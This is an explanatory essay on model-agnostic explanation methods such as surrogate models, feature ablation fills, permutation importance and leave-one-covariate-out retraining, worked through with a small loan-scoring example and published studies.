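# Explaining a Model from the Outside: Surrogate Models and Input Ablation

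## Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

Model-agnostic explanation is a family of techniques for finding out what a trained machine-learning model responds to without examining its internal workings. An investigator gives the model inputs, records the outputs, and draws conclusions from the pattern. The techniques rely almost entirely on two methods: fitting a simpler model that imitates the original, and removing or altering parts of the input to see how much the output changes.

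These techniques are widely used. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 81% of the firms already using AI also used some explanation method. The two most popular methods, both of which can run on a model's outputs alone, were feature importance, at 72%, and Shapley values (which average a feature's effect over every combination of the other features), at 64%.

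For this purpose, a trained model is a function f that takes an input and returns a number, such as a probability or a price. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) make no assumption about the structure of f, which may be a deep neural network, a collection of decision trees or anything else. The input consists of features, the units whose influence someone wants to measure. A feature can be a column in a table, a patch of an image, a word or a whole sentence. A query is one run of the model on one input, and the work these methods require is counted in queries. A method is model-agnostic if it works on any model that accepts queries. A black box is a model that someone uses only through its inputs and outputs, even if its code is available.

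### A small loan model

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no features. A is 1 if the applicant has a steady income, B is 1 if the applicant has missed no payments, and C is 1 if the applicant owns a home. Otherwise each is 0. The score, which the bank reads as the chance of repayment, is

f = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.2B + 0.2AB

C is not in the formula, so the model does not use it. Half the applicants have A = 1, half have B = 1, and A and B are independent. A and C are always equal, because everyone with a steady income owns a home and nobody else does. Real bank data is never this tidy, but columns that nearly duplicate each other are common. So there are four kinds of applicant.

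| Steady income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Owns a home (C) | Score | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 25% |

The applicant to be explained is in the last row, with A = B = C = 1 and a score of 0.9.

The formula explains the model, but an outside investigator can see only the scores. With three yes-or-no features, the investigator can query all eight possible inputs, but thirty such features make over a billion. The investigator then has to choose which queries to make and how to summarize the answers, and most of the disagreements in the field are about those choices.

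Two properties of the loan model cause most of the trouble that explanation methods run into. One is the term 0.2AB, which makes A and B interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A steady income adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant who has missed payments and 0.5 to the score of one who has not, so income has no single contribution to the score. The separate effects also don't add up to the combined effect. For the applicant in the last row, switching A to 0 lowers the score by 0.5 and switching B to 0 lowers it by 0.4, a total of 0.9. Switching both to 0 lowers it by only 0.7, because both separate figures include the same 0.2.

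Such cases are common in language. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, explained why a neural network rated the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. Their explanation gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", although the two words produced the positive rating only in combination.

The other peculiarity is that A and C are redundant. The formula 0.2 + 0.3C + 0.2B + 0.2BC gives every real applicant exactly the same score as f, so the model's scores on real applicants can't show which of the two features it uses. Querying the model about someone with a steady income and no home would show which. But this is an unrealistic input because the combination never occurs in the data. A real model would have seen no such examples in training, so its output there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on actual people.

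Retraining the model without one feature at a time does not help either, because a model retrained without A can get the same information from C. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that this procedure would rate two perfectly correlated features as unimportant even if they are highly predictive.

### Why stay outside

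Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs is often the only option, because a firm that buys predictions from a supplier may have access to nothing else. Wraight (2026) reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that, in a fourth survey of British financial firms by the same two regulators, third-party AI made up 53% of the systems that firms rated most material, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Limited transparency was named by 34% as a major constraint on adopting such systems.

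Access does not always help, though. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Many models are too complicated even for owners who can inspect them freely. Ribeiro and colleagues mention random forests with thousands of trees. Each tree is a readable list of yes-or-no questions, but the prediction combines all the trees, and nobody can keep track of thousands at once. Gradient boosting, which also adds up many small trees, was the most popular type of model in the 2024 survey, with 32% of reported uses.

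Explaining models from their inputs and outputs also lets us compare different kinds of models, even when their internals are available and small enough to read. A bank choosing between a linear formula and a neural network can read the coefficients of one and the weights of the other, but the two sets of numbers are not comparable. It can instead give both models the same inputs and compare how they respond. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the sentence "This is not bad." to a logistic regression on single words and to a neural network that worked on numerical encodings of whole sentences. They presented both explanations as weights on the same words. If the bank later replaced its model, it could also keep the explanations in the form its staff had learned to read.

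### What there is to ask

These methods all explain a model after it has been trained. The alternative is to train a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula with few terms. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* calls this interpretability by design, and Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on it. How simple the model must be depends a good deal on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050 rules. The loan formula is readable, so it is a black box only to someone who can't see it.

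A local question about a model concerns one prediction, such as why this applicant scored 0.9. A global question concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, such as how much missed payments affect this bank's scores. The two answers can differ and both be correct. A clean payment record adds 0.4 to the score of the applicant in the last row, because that applicant also has a steady income. It adds 0.2 for applicants without a steady income, and the average over all applicants is 0.3. Both local and global methods usually produce an attribution, which is a set of scores with one number per feature.

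"Influence" can mean influence on the model's predictions or on its accuracy, and measuring accuracy requires knowing the actual outcomes, in this case who repaid. Suppose past missed payments do not help predict future repayment, whatever the applicant's income. B still moves the score by 0.2 or 0.4, so it has a large influence on the predictions, but it makes them less accurate. If the bank averaged its scores over B, giving 0.7 to everyone with a steady income and 0.3 to everyone else, its mean squared error would fall by 0.025.

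Covert and colleagues address the accuracy question by defining the predictive power of a set of features as the model's average error when it has to give everyone its mean prediction, minus its average error when it can use those features. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) calls methods that compare sets of features in this way "loss-based", where loss is the usual term for a penalty on wrong predictions.

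Some studies report both a feature's effect on a model's accuracy and its effect on the predictions themselves. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) concerns games in which players pay into a common pot and can sometimes punish one another. The researchers trained five models with quite different structures to predict how well groups would do when punishment was available. To measure each feature's effect on accuracy, they shuffled its values and measured how much worse the predictions on unseen data became. Communication ranked first in all five models, but the rankings of the other features differed. The models still broadly agreed on whether a given feature pushed predictions up or down, so the accuracy rankings alone would make them seem less alike than they are.

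### Surrogates and removal

A surrogate is a simpler model that an investigator fits to the black box's outputs and then interprets in its place. The investigator runs the black box on a set of inputs and trains the surrogate to reproduce the outputs, whether or not they are correct. For the loan model, the best-fitting formula without a joint term is 0.15 + 0.4A + 0.3B. It is easier to read than f, but it differs from f by 0.05 on all four scores. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the black box's. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate can perfectly copy an inaccurate model.

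A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still use different features from the model, as the version of the loan formula with C in place of A shows. Rudin describes a possible real example. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the outputs of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

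Removal, or ablation, means withholding a feature from the model and recording what changes. Few models accept a missing input, so the investigator either replaces the feature with something else or retrains the model without it. Setting A (steady income) to 0 for the applicant in the last row lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4, so the method attributes 0.5 to steady income. But this change also creates a homeowner with no steady income, a kind of applicant the bank has never seen. A different replacement value could give a different figure, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind.

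*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces input ablation to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. It identifies 26 published methods that rely on this idea and sorts them by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it summarises each feature's influence. One of the 26, LIME, combines ablation with a surrogate model by altering the input around a single prediction and fitting a simple model to the results.

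### The model and the world

Both methods describe how a model behaves, but they don't show cause and effect in the world. When the investigator switches A to 0 and the score drops, the switch caused the drop, but only inside the bank's formula. Querying the model can't show whether a steady income makes people repay their loans. People with steady incomes might repay more often because they are older or have relatives who can help.

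The confusion seems to be common. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) says that practitioners routinely mistake a feature's importance to a model for its impact in the world, and have probably made business and medical decisions based on that mistake. Molnar, König and colleagues, in *General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models*, list unjustified causal interpretations among the standard mistakes. Sarpong and Commey say that an attribution can have a causal meaning, but only under assumptions about how the data were generated, which authors rarely state and which are even more rarely true.

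The redundant pair illustrates the gap. The formula f fits the bank's records equally well with C in place of A, so another training run could have produced a model that scores home ownership and ignores income. Correct explanations of the two models would name different features, even though the facts about who repays would be the same.

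## What it means to remove an input

Few models can run with an input missing, so removing a feature usually means replacing it with something else, called the fill. The result can depend heavily on the fill. Removing steady income from the applicant who scored 0.9 lowers the score by 0.5 with one common fill, by 0.25 with another, and not at all with a third.

### Three choices

Covert and colleagues sort methods by their choices of removal, behaviour and summary. Removal turns the model f, which needs every feature, into a function F that can make a prediction from any subset of them. F must agree with f when all features are present, and its output must not depend on the original values of removed features.

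The behaviour can be the model's prediction for one case, the error of that prediction, or the average error over a dataset. It can also be the difference between the model's prediction from some of the features and its prediction from all of them. An investigator can measure this difference without knowing the actual outcomes.

The simplest summary is the change in the prediction after removing one feature from the complete input. An investigator can also start with no features and add one, fit an additive formula to the results of many removals, or compute Shapley values. Some methods search for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction high, rather than score each feature.

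| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| PredDiff | Conditional draws | One prediction | Remove one feature at a time |
| Permutation test | Marginal draws | Error over a dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| Feature ablation | Retrained models | Error over a dataset | Remove one feature at a time |
| LIME for images | A default colour | One prediction | Fit an additive formula |
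| KernelSHAP | Marginal draws | One prediction | Shapley values |

The three choices can be combined in any way, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Listing the choices separately also makes it easier to see why two methods disagree. For example, occlusion, which blanks out one patch of an image at a time, differs from PredDiff only in the fill, so if the two highlight different patches of the same photograph, the fill is the reason.

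### The fills

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, write most fills as formulas. Let k stand for the values that the investigator keeps. A fixed fill r gives

F(k) = f(k, r)

The value r is often zero, but it can also be a grey pixel or a column's average. Setting A to 0 takes only one query and lowers the applicant's score to 0.4, but the choice of zero is arbitrary. In the bank's data, A = 0 means "no steady income", not "income unknown". If an applicant already has no steady income, setting A to 0 changes nothing, so income appears to have no influence even though the lack of it is lowering the score.

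For images, some methods blur the region instead. Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, because large shapes such as mountains remain visible.

A marginal fill draws the missing values at random from the whole dataset and averages the resulting predictions:

F(k) = E[f(k, R)]

Here R is a random draw of the removed features and E is the average over all draws. Half of the bank's applicants have a steady income, so the score becomes 0.65, the average of 0.4 and 0.9. For an applicant with neither a steady income nor a clean payment record, filling in income the same way raises the score from 0.2 to 0.35, so the lack of a steady income now correctly counts against the applicant.

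This fill has several versions. If the investigator removes A and C together, both replacements can come from the same row of the data, which keeps them equal. Drawing each one separately would make them disagree half the time. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts nevertheless rated explanations with separate draws as the clearest. LIME's version for tables draws a category different from the original. For an applicant with A = 1, the only alternative is 0, and the drop is again 0.5. This version depends on the value it is supposed to hide, so it fails the second condition on F.

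A conditional fill averages only over values that are consistent with the features that remain:

F(k) = E[f(k, R) | k]

The applicant's home implies a steady income, so the fill for A is always 1 and the score stays at 0.9. Removing C alone also leaves the score at 0.9. Removing both leaves only the clean payment record, and applicants with a clean record score 0.65 on average, so the score drops by 0.25.

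Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, set out the main options as a baseline (a fixed value), a marginal fill and a conditional fill. This is what each does when the investigator removes A alone:

| Fill for A | Score after removal | Drop | Queries with A = 0 and C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.4 | 0.5 | All |
| Marginal | 0.65 | 0.25 | Half |
| Conditional | 0.9 | 0 | None |

The conditional fill is easy to compute here because there are only four kinds of applicant. A dataset with thirty columns may contain no other row that matches the features an investigator wants to keep. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so investigators must approximate it.

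One approach is to train a generative model to propose plausible values for the gaps. For images, this is called inpainting, and the model fills in a missing region to match its surroundings. Another approach is to train a second model to reproduce the original model's outputs from partial inputs, with a special value marking each gap. A developer can also train the original model on inputs with gaps, so that it learns to treat the special value as missing information.

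The most direct approach is to train a separate model g on the remaining features, so that F(k) = g(k). If the bank's scores match the true repayment rates, a model trained without A will learn to use C and still give the applicant 0.9. Covert and colleagues prove that separate models, the second model and training with gaps all reproduce the conditional fill if the trained models are optimal. But training a separate model for every subset of thirty features would require over a billion models.

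Decision trees allow a shortcut. One version of TreeSHAP, a method for computing Shapley values on trees, follows both branches when it reaches a split on a removed feature, and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went that way. Covert and colleagues call this a rough approximation to the conditional fill and find that it is not consistent with any data distribution.

### Unrealistic inputs

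The zero fill and the marginal fill both run the loan model on the imaginary homeowner with no steady income, and training doesn't control what a model outputs for such an input. Suppose the bank's formula had an extra term, C − A. Every real applicant would keep the same score, but the imaginary homeowner would score 1.4 instead of 0.4. With a zero fill, taking away the applicant's steady income would then seem to raise the chance of repayment from 90% to 140%.

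Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, give the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column, a marginal fill, means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters in simulations where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1 and the others had weights from 0 to 1.5. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples, then shuffled one column at a time and recorded how much the predictions got worse. When the features were independent, this test ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the test on forests and networks ranked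 those two above the other three features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear models was still correct.

The cause was extrapolation, or predicting where there is little or no training data. Hooker and Mentch showed this with a simpler case, in which the outcome depended on one feature and a second, irrelevant feature closely tracked it. On a plot of the two features, the real data lay along a diagonal band, but shuffling scattered the points over the whole square. Inside the band, the random forest correctly ignored the second feature. In the empty corners, each tree predicted the average outcome from one end of the band or the other, so the forest's predictions shifted with the irrelevant feature, which made that feature look important. The neural networks went wrong in a different way. When a hundred of them were trained on data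 of the same kind, their predictions disagreed more the farther a point lay from the band.

With weak correlations, the distortion disappeared in larger samples, but with strong ones it was still there at 5,000 examples.

Unrealistic inputs can also distort explanations of linear models. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with products of pairs of features to a well-known set of Boston house prices, which average about 22.5. The regression predicted a price of 6 for a house with a market value of 8.8. To explain that prediction, the standard Shapley calculation ran the regression on unrealistic combinations of features and got predicted prices as low as −1000. As a result, it gave the property tax rate a score of 448.

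Shuffling a single column, the share of land zoned for large lots, raised the same regression's squared error by about 220, whereas guessing the average price for every house would give an error of about 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the fill to more plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72. A random forest trained on the same houses was much less affected. Its predictions are averages of training prices, so they can be wrong but can't fall to −1000.

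Image classifiers have the same problem with blank patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that hiding a small part of a photograph made convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, choose the wrong class, no matter which part was hidden. The networks seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask. LIME, which relies on such masks, gave inconsistent explanations that were indistinguishable from random ones.

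A model with built-in support for missing values can still have this bias. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) found that the missing-value option in XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, made the bias worse on two medical datasets.

### The dispute over the right fill

Many researchers reject the conditional fill, even though unrealistic inputs seem to be a strong reason to prefer it. The dispute grew out of SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values. Its creators, Lundberg and Lee, defined removal with the conditional fill but approximated it with the marginal fill, which was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee should have defined removal with the marginal fill.

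One argument for the marginal fill is based on treating the model as a small causal system in which the inputs cause the output. An applicant's real income is distinct from the value that a clerk types into the bank's form, and typing a value into one box does not change the other boxes. So when an investigator fixes some inputs by hand, the rest should keep their usual distribution, as they do in the marginal fill. In causal inference, fixing inputs this way is an intervention, which is why many papers call the marginal fill "interventional" and the conditional one "observational". The argument needs no assumptions about what causes what in the outside world.

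Janzing and colleagues also show that the conditional fill can credit a feature that the model never uses. In the loan model, home ownership (C) is such a feature. Without any features, the best guess at an applicant's score is the average, 0.5. Once the investigator adds C = 1, the conditional average rises to 0.7, because every homeowner has a steady income. C gets credit for 0.2 although it does not appear in the formula. With the marginal fill, the average stays at 0.5.

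They supported this with tests on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor readings, in which the marginal fill came closer to the right answer. However, they defined the right answer as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is what the marginal fill gives for a linear model. Anyone who favours the conditional fill would reject that definition, so the tests add little to the argument.

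By contrast, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, favor the conditional fill. If two models give identical outputs on all realistic inputs, the conditional fill explains them identically, whereas the marginal fill may not. They think the marginal fill can therefore be used to hide discrimination. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it with a penalty for depending on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data, but its marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

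Janzing and colleagues could fairly reply that the second network does not use the sex column, but that would not reassure a regulator who wants to know whether women still get lower predictions. Likewise, a bank that swapped A for C could truthfully say that it ignores income, even though no one's score would change.

Frye and colleagues also tested both fills on a detector of unusual cases. In 99% of their simulated data, twenty features were noisy readings of one hidden value. In the remaining 1%, the first five features pointed to the opposite value, so a correct explanation of why a case was unusual had to give those five the highest scores. The detector was 100% accurate. The marginal explanations were wrong for a quarter of the unusual cases when there was almost no noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while the conditional ones were wrong far less often. The marginal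 fill mixes values from different rows, which here created new unusual cases that distorted the scores.

Covert and colleagues defend the conditional fill by proving that it is the only one that agrees with both the model and the real distribution of the data. If F is a prediction from partial information, it should obey the laws of probability. Every applicant with a clean record and a home scores 0.9, so a prediction from those two facts has to be 0.9. The marginal fill gives 0.65, which is not the average score of any such group. I think the proof is less decisive than it looks, because Janzing and colleagues want to know how the model responds to an intervention and don't need F to be a prediction from partial information. Covert and colleagues themselves accept that other fills may be better for someone interested in the model's mechanism.

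Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right fill depends on the question. They trained a model on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, once using the marginal fill and once using the conditional fill, and reset the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to correlated features that the model barely used. An applicant who wants to know what changes the lender's score therefore needs the marginal fill.

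Their other experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a linear model of a type that keeps only a few features from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did. This matters to a biologist, who uses the model only to find the genes. The marginal fill did about as well once Chen and colleagues switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

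Chen and colleagues make the best argument here. The census example is about the information behind a prediction and the typed form is about the formula, so the two sides are mostly answering different questions. The two fills agree when the features are independent. But choosing the question does not remove unrealistic inputs. The Boston regression does output a price of −1000, but that doesn't help explain its prediction for a real house. Sarpong and Commey describe one compromise, which keeps the intervention but allows only combinations of features that fit the data.

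*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal fill, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard. Because practice varies, anyone reading a Shapley score has to check which fill produced it.

### Photorealistic fills

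Inpainting can remove an object from an image without leaving an obvious hole. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies that replaced lesions with realistic healthy tissue. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured what such fills add to LIME by comparing its usual fill, which paints each removed patch in the patch's average colour, with two inpainting networks, the older DeepFill and the newer LaMa.

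They first measured realism as the distance between a classifier's internal responses to 10,000 real photographs and its responses to 50,000 altered ones. A lower distance means the responses are more alike. LaMa scored 6.7, flat colour 30.5 and DeepFill 56.5, so by this measure DeepFill, the older inpainting network, produced less realistic images than flat colour did.

The explanations themselves improved less. Lindl and colleagues cropped 100 photographs to the regions each explanation rated highest and measured how confidently the classifier recognised each crop, penalising large crops. On this measure, where lower is better, the best average was −1.82 for LaMa, −1.74 for DeepFill and −1.63 for flat colour. Scores varied much more between photographs than between methods, with the middle half spanning more than a point. LaMa also took about 12 seconds per explanation, compared with 4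 for flat colour, and its rankings were slightly less consistent across repeated runs.

LaMa clearly improved some individual cases. In a photograph of a band-aid, LIME ranked the band-aid as the most important patch with LaMa's fill, but not with any of eight fixed-colour fills. A fixed-colour fill can fail because its colour is close to the original or because its outline reveals the object.

Inpainting can also restore the feature it was meant to remove. In one photograph the mask covered three rose hips but left traces of them around the edges, and LaMa reconstructed the rose hips from those traces. The same thing happens in the loan model, where home ownership indicates steady income, so the conditional fill restores A = 1. Lindl and colleagues widened the mask by a few pixels, which made the rose hips disappear and the classifier's confidence drop. The wider mask also removes part of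 the neighbouring patches, so some of the drop may be due to losing those parts.

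## Removing or changing one input at a time

Once an investigator has chosen a fill, the simplest way to use it is to remove one feature, record how the model's output changes, put the feature back and go on to the next. This takes few queries, and the result is easy to explain to someone who knows nothing about machine learning. But changing one feature at a time doesn't show what two features do together. In the loan model, that matters for A and B, which interact, and for A and C, which duplicate each other.

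### Occlusion and leave-one-out

Leave-one-out applies the idea to a single prediction. The score of feature j is

f(x) − F(x without j)

where x is the complete input and F is the model's output after the removal. With a fixed fill, a table of thirty columns takes 31 queries, one for the original input and one for each column.

Occlusion applies the leave-one-out method to images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used it to test whether an image classifier was finding the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across the photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the classifier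 was locating objects, though they illustrated this with only three photographs.

Zeiler and Fergus also examined the group of units inside the network that responded most strongly to each photograph. In a picture of a car, those units responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. A strong response inside the network was therefore a poor guide to what the output depended on. They could tell only because they had covered parts of the image and watched how the output changed.

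Occlusion can also show that a model has learned the wrong thing. Biologists tell right whales apart by the patches of rough skin on their heads, and *Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) describes a network that should have learned to do the same. Blacking out one small square of the image at a time showed that the network was also responding to water and splashes.

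A more detailed map takes more queries. In an example from *Convolutional neural network based decoders for surface codes* (2023), a 4 × 4 patch moves across a 28 × 28 image four pixels at a time and produces a 7 × 7 map, which takes 49 queries plus one for the untouched image. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would raise the 49 to 625. The patch's fill can mislead here too. *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022) points out that a grey square on the background of a handwritten digit might look like a 0, or like part of an 8 or a 9.

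For the loan applicant who scored 0.9, leave-one-out with a zero fill counts the joint 0.2 from A and B twice, so the scores add up to more than the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs. An investigator could instead add each feature on its own to the empty input, but then neither score includes the joint 0.2.

| Feature | Removed from the full input | Added to the empty input |
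|---|---|---|
| Steady income (A) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| No missed payments (B) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Owns a home (C) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Actual gap | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Each number in the table is the correct answer to a "what if" question about one feature. It would be a mistake to read the numbers as shares of the score, for instance by telling the applicant that income accounts for five ninths of it.

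Redundant features cause the opposite problem, called masking. Suppose the bank gave a score of 0.9 to anyone with a steady income or a home, and 0.2 to everyone else. If an applicant had both, removing either one would change nothing because the other would be enough to keep the score at 0.9. Each feature would be assigned an importance of 0, although removing both would lower the score by 0.7. Similarly, covering one of a dog's eyes in a photograph might have no effect because the other eye is still visible.

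### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures how much a whole model's accuracy depends on a feature. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests. The investigator measures the model's average error on data with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that each row receives some other row's value, and measures the error again:

importance of j = average L(y, f(x with j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

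L is the loss, such as the squared difference between the outcome y and the prediction. Shuffling a column is a marginal fill with one random draw per row. It keeps the column's overall distribution but breaks its connection to the outcome and the other columns.

Breiman shuffled the inputs of each tree separately and tested the tree on cases left out of its training sample. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs of the model as a whole, so their version works for any model. They also prefer a ratio to a difference, and define a model's reliance on a feature as its error after shuffling that feature divided by its error before. A reliance of 2 means shuffling doubles the error, and 1 means the error stays the same. Values below 1 are possible if, for example, the model treats a feature as a good sign when it is a bad one.

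The result of a single shuffle depends on chance, so investigators usually repeat the shuffle and average the results. With 1,000 rows, thirty columns and ten shuffles of each column, this takes 301,000 queries but no training. Fisher and colleagues remove the randomness by pairing each row with the values from all the other rows, which takes 999,000 queries per column for the same 1,000 rows. They also describe a method that needs only 1,000 queries per column, in which they split the data in half and swap the column's values between the halves.

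In the loan model, suppose the true repayment rates equal the bank's scores, so the model starts with no error. (The ratio is then undefined, so only the difference will do.) Half of the applicants keep their value of A after a shuffle. For the rest, the score moves by 0.3 if they have missed payments and by 0.5 if they have not. The squared error therefore rises by

½ × (0.3² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.085

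The same calculation gives 0.05 for B, and C scores 0 because it is not in the formula.

It is hard to say whether 0.085 is a lot. If the bank gave every applicant the average score of 0.5, its squared error would be only 0.065, so shuffling one column causes more error than discarding all three. This happens because shuffling replaces real values with false ones instead of removing them, and the formula treats a false income exactly like a real one.

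The scale is also easy to misread. Hooker and Mentch show that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, a feature's score is proportional to the square of its coefficient. If two features vary equally and one has twice the weight of the other, it gets four times the score. The ranking is still right in that case, but the scores exaggerate the ratio between the two effects.

### Shuffling among similar rows

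Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, object that shuffling a column breaks both the feature's connection to the outcome and its connection to the other features. An investigator wants to know whether the feature helps to predict the outcome, but its connection to the other features can also raise the score. In their example, hospitals with more surgical complications also have more deaths, but this connection disappears among equally ill patients, so the complication rate adds little if you already know how ill the patients are.

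Their remedy is to shuffle a feature only among rows that are similar in other respects. For each tree in a forest, they divide the data into a grid of cells at the points where the tree splits the other features. They shuffle the feature within each cell, measure how much accuracy the tree loses on the cases left out of its training, and average the losses over all trees. The grid needs to cover only the features noticeably correlated with the one being tested.

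They tried this on simulated data with twelve features. The first four, with weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0, were strongly correlated with one another. The next four had weights of the same size but were independent, and the last four had no effect. Ordinary permutation greatly overrated the correlated group. With the new scheme, the two correlated features with a weight of 5 scored about the same as the two independent ones. The correlated features with weights of 2 and 0 still scored too high, but by much less.

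Shuffling was only one of two causes of the overrating. The other was that the forests did use the feature with a weight of 0, because a useless feature that closely tracks a useful one can seem just as good for a tree's first split. Its high score was therefore partly accurate about the forest, though misleading about the data. In the loan model, C is perfectly correlated with A but still scores 0 because the formula doesn't use it.

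Conditional scores need just as much care. With the loan data, shuffling A only among applicants with the same value of C changes nothing, so A scores 0 even though the formula uses it. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, using the true formula so that model errors could not affect the results. When the first two features were independent, each scored 0.167. At a correlation of 0.9, each scored 0.033, less than the 0.044 of a feature with half their weight.

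The higher scores from ordinary permutation are therefore probably not always a bias. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* argues that whether they are depends on the application. In genetics, markers that sit close together on a chromosome tend to be correlated, and a cluster of high scores may help researchers find the variant that matters. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, let the analyst choose with a threshold that moves the score towards the ordinary or the conditional version.

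### Dropping a column and retraining

An investigator who can retrain the model can avoid filling in values altogether. Lei and colleagues proposed such a method in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) under the name LOCO, for "leave one covariate out" (a covariate is a feature). They train a model on part of the data, train it again without feature j, and compare the errors of the two models on new cases:

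LOCO of j = average L(y, g(x without j)) − average L(y, f(x))

Here g is the retrained model. Neither model has to make a prediction for a pregnant man or a homeowner without an income. This requires one training run per feature, so a table with thirty columns needs thirty new models.

In the loan model, dropping A or C costs nothing, because each can stand in for the other. Dropping B costs 0.025.

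| Feature | Shuffle | Shuffle among similar rows | Drop and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income (A) | 0.085 | 0 | 0 |
| No missed payments (B) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Owns a home (C) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for B differ by a factor of two, although B has no duplicate. A model trained without B is fitted to predict as well as possible from the other inputs, whereas the original model still uses B and receives false values for it. Hooker and Mentch prove that the two methods' scores differ by the same factor in linear models, apart from a small error that shrinks as the data grow. Scores from different methods are therefore not comparable, even when they rank the inputs in the same order.

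The zeros for A and C are another case of masking. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, demonstrates it with a random forest that predicts bicycle rentals. Temperature was one of the two most important features, but after the chapter added an exact copy of the temperature column, both columns scored almost zero. A bank that deleted both A and C because of their zeros in the table above would increase its squared error by 0.0425. The chapter advises removing one feature at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal.

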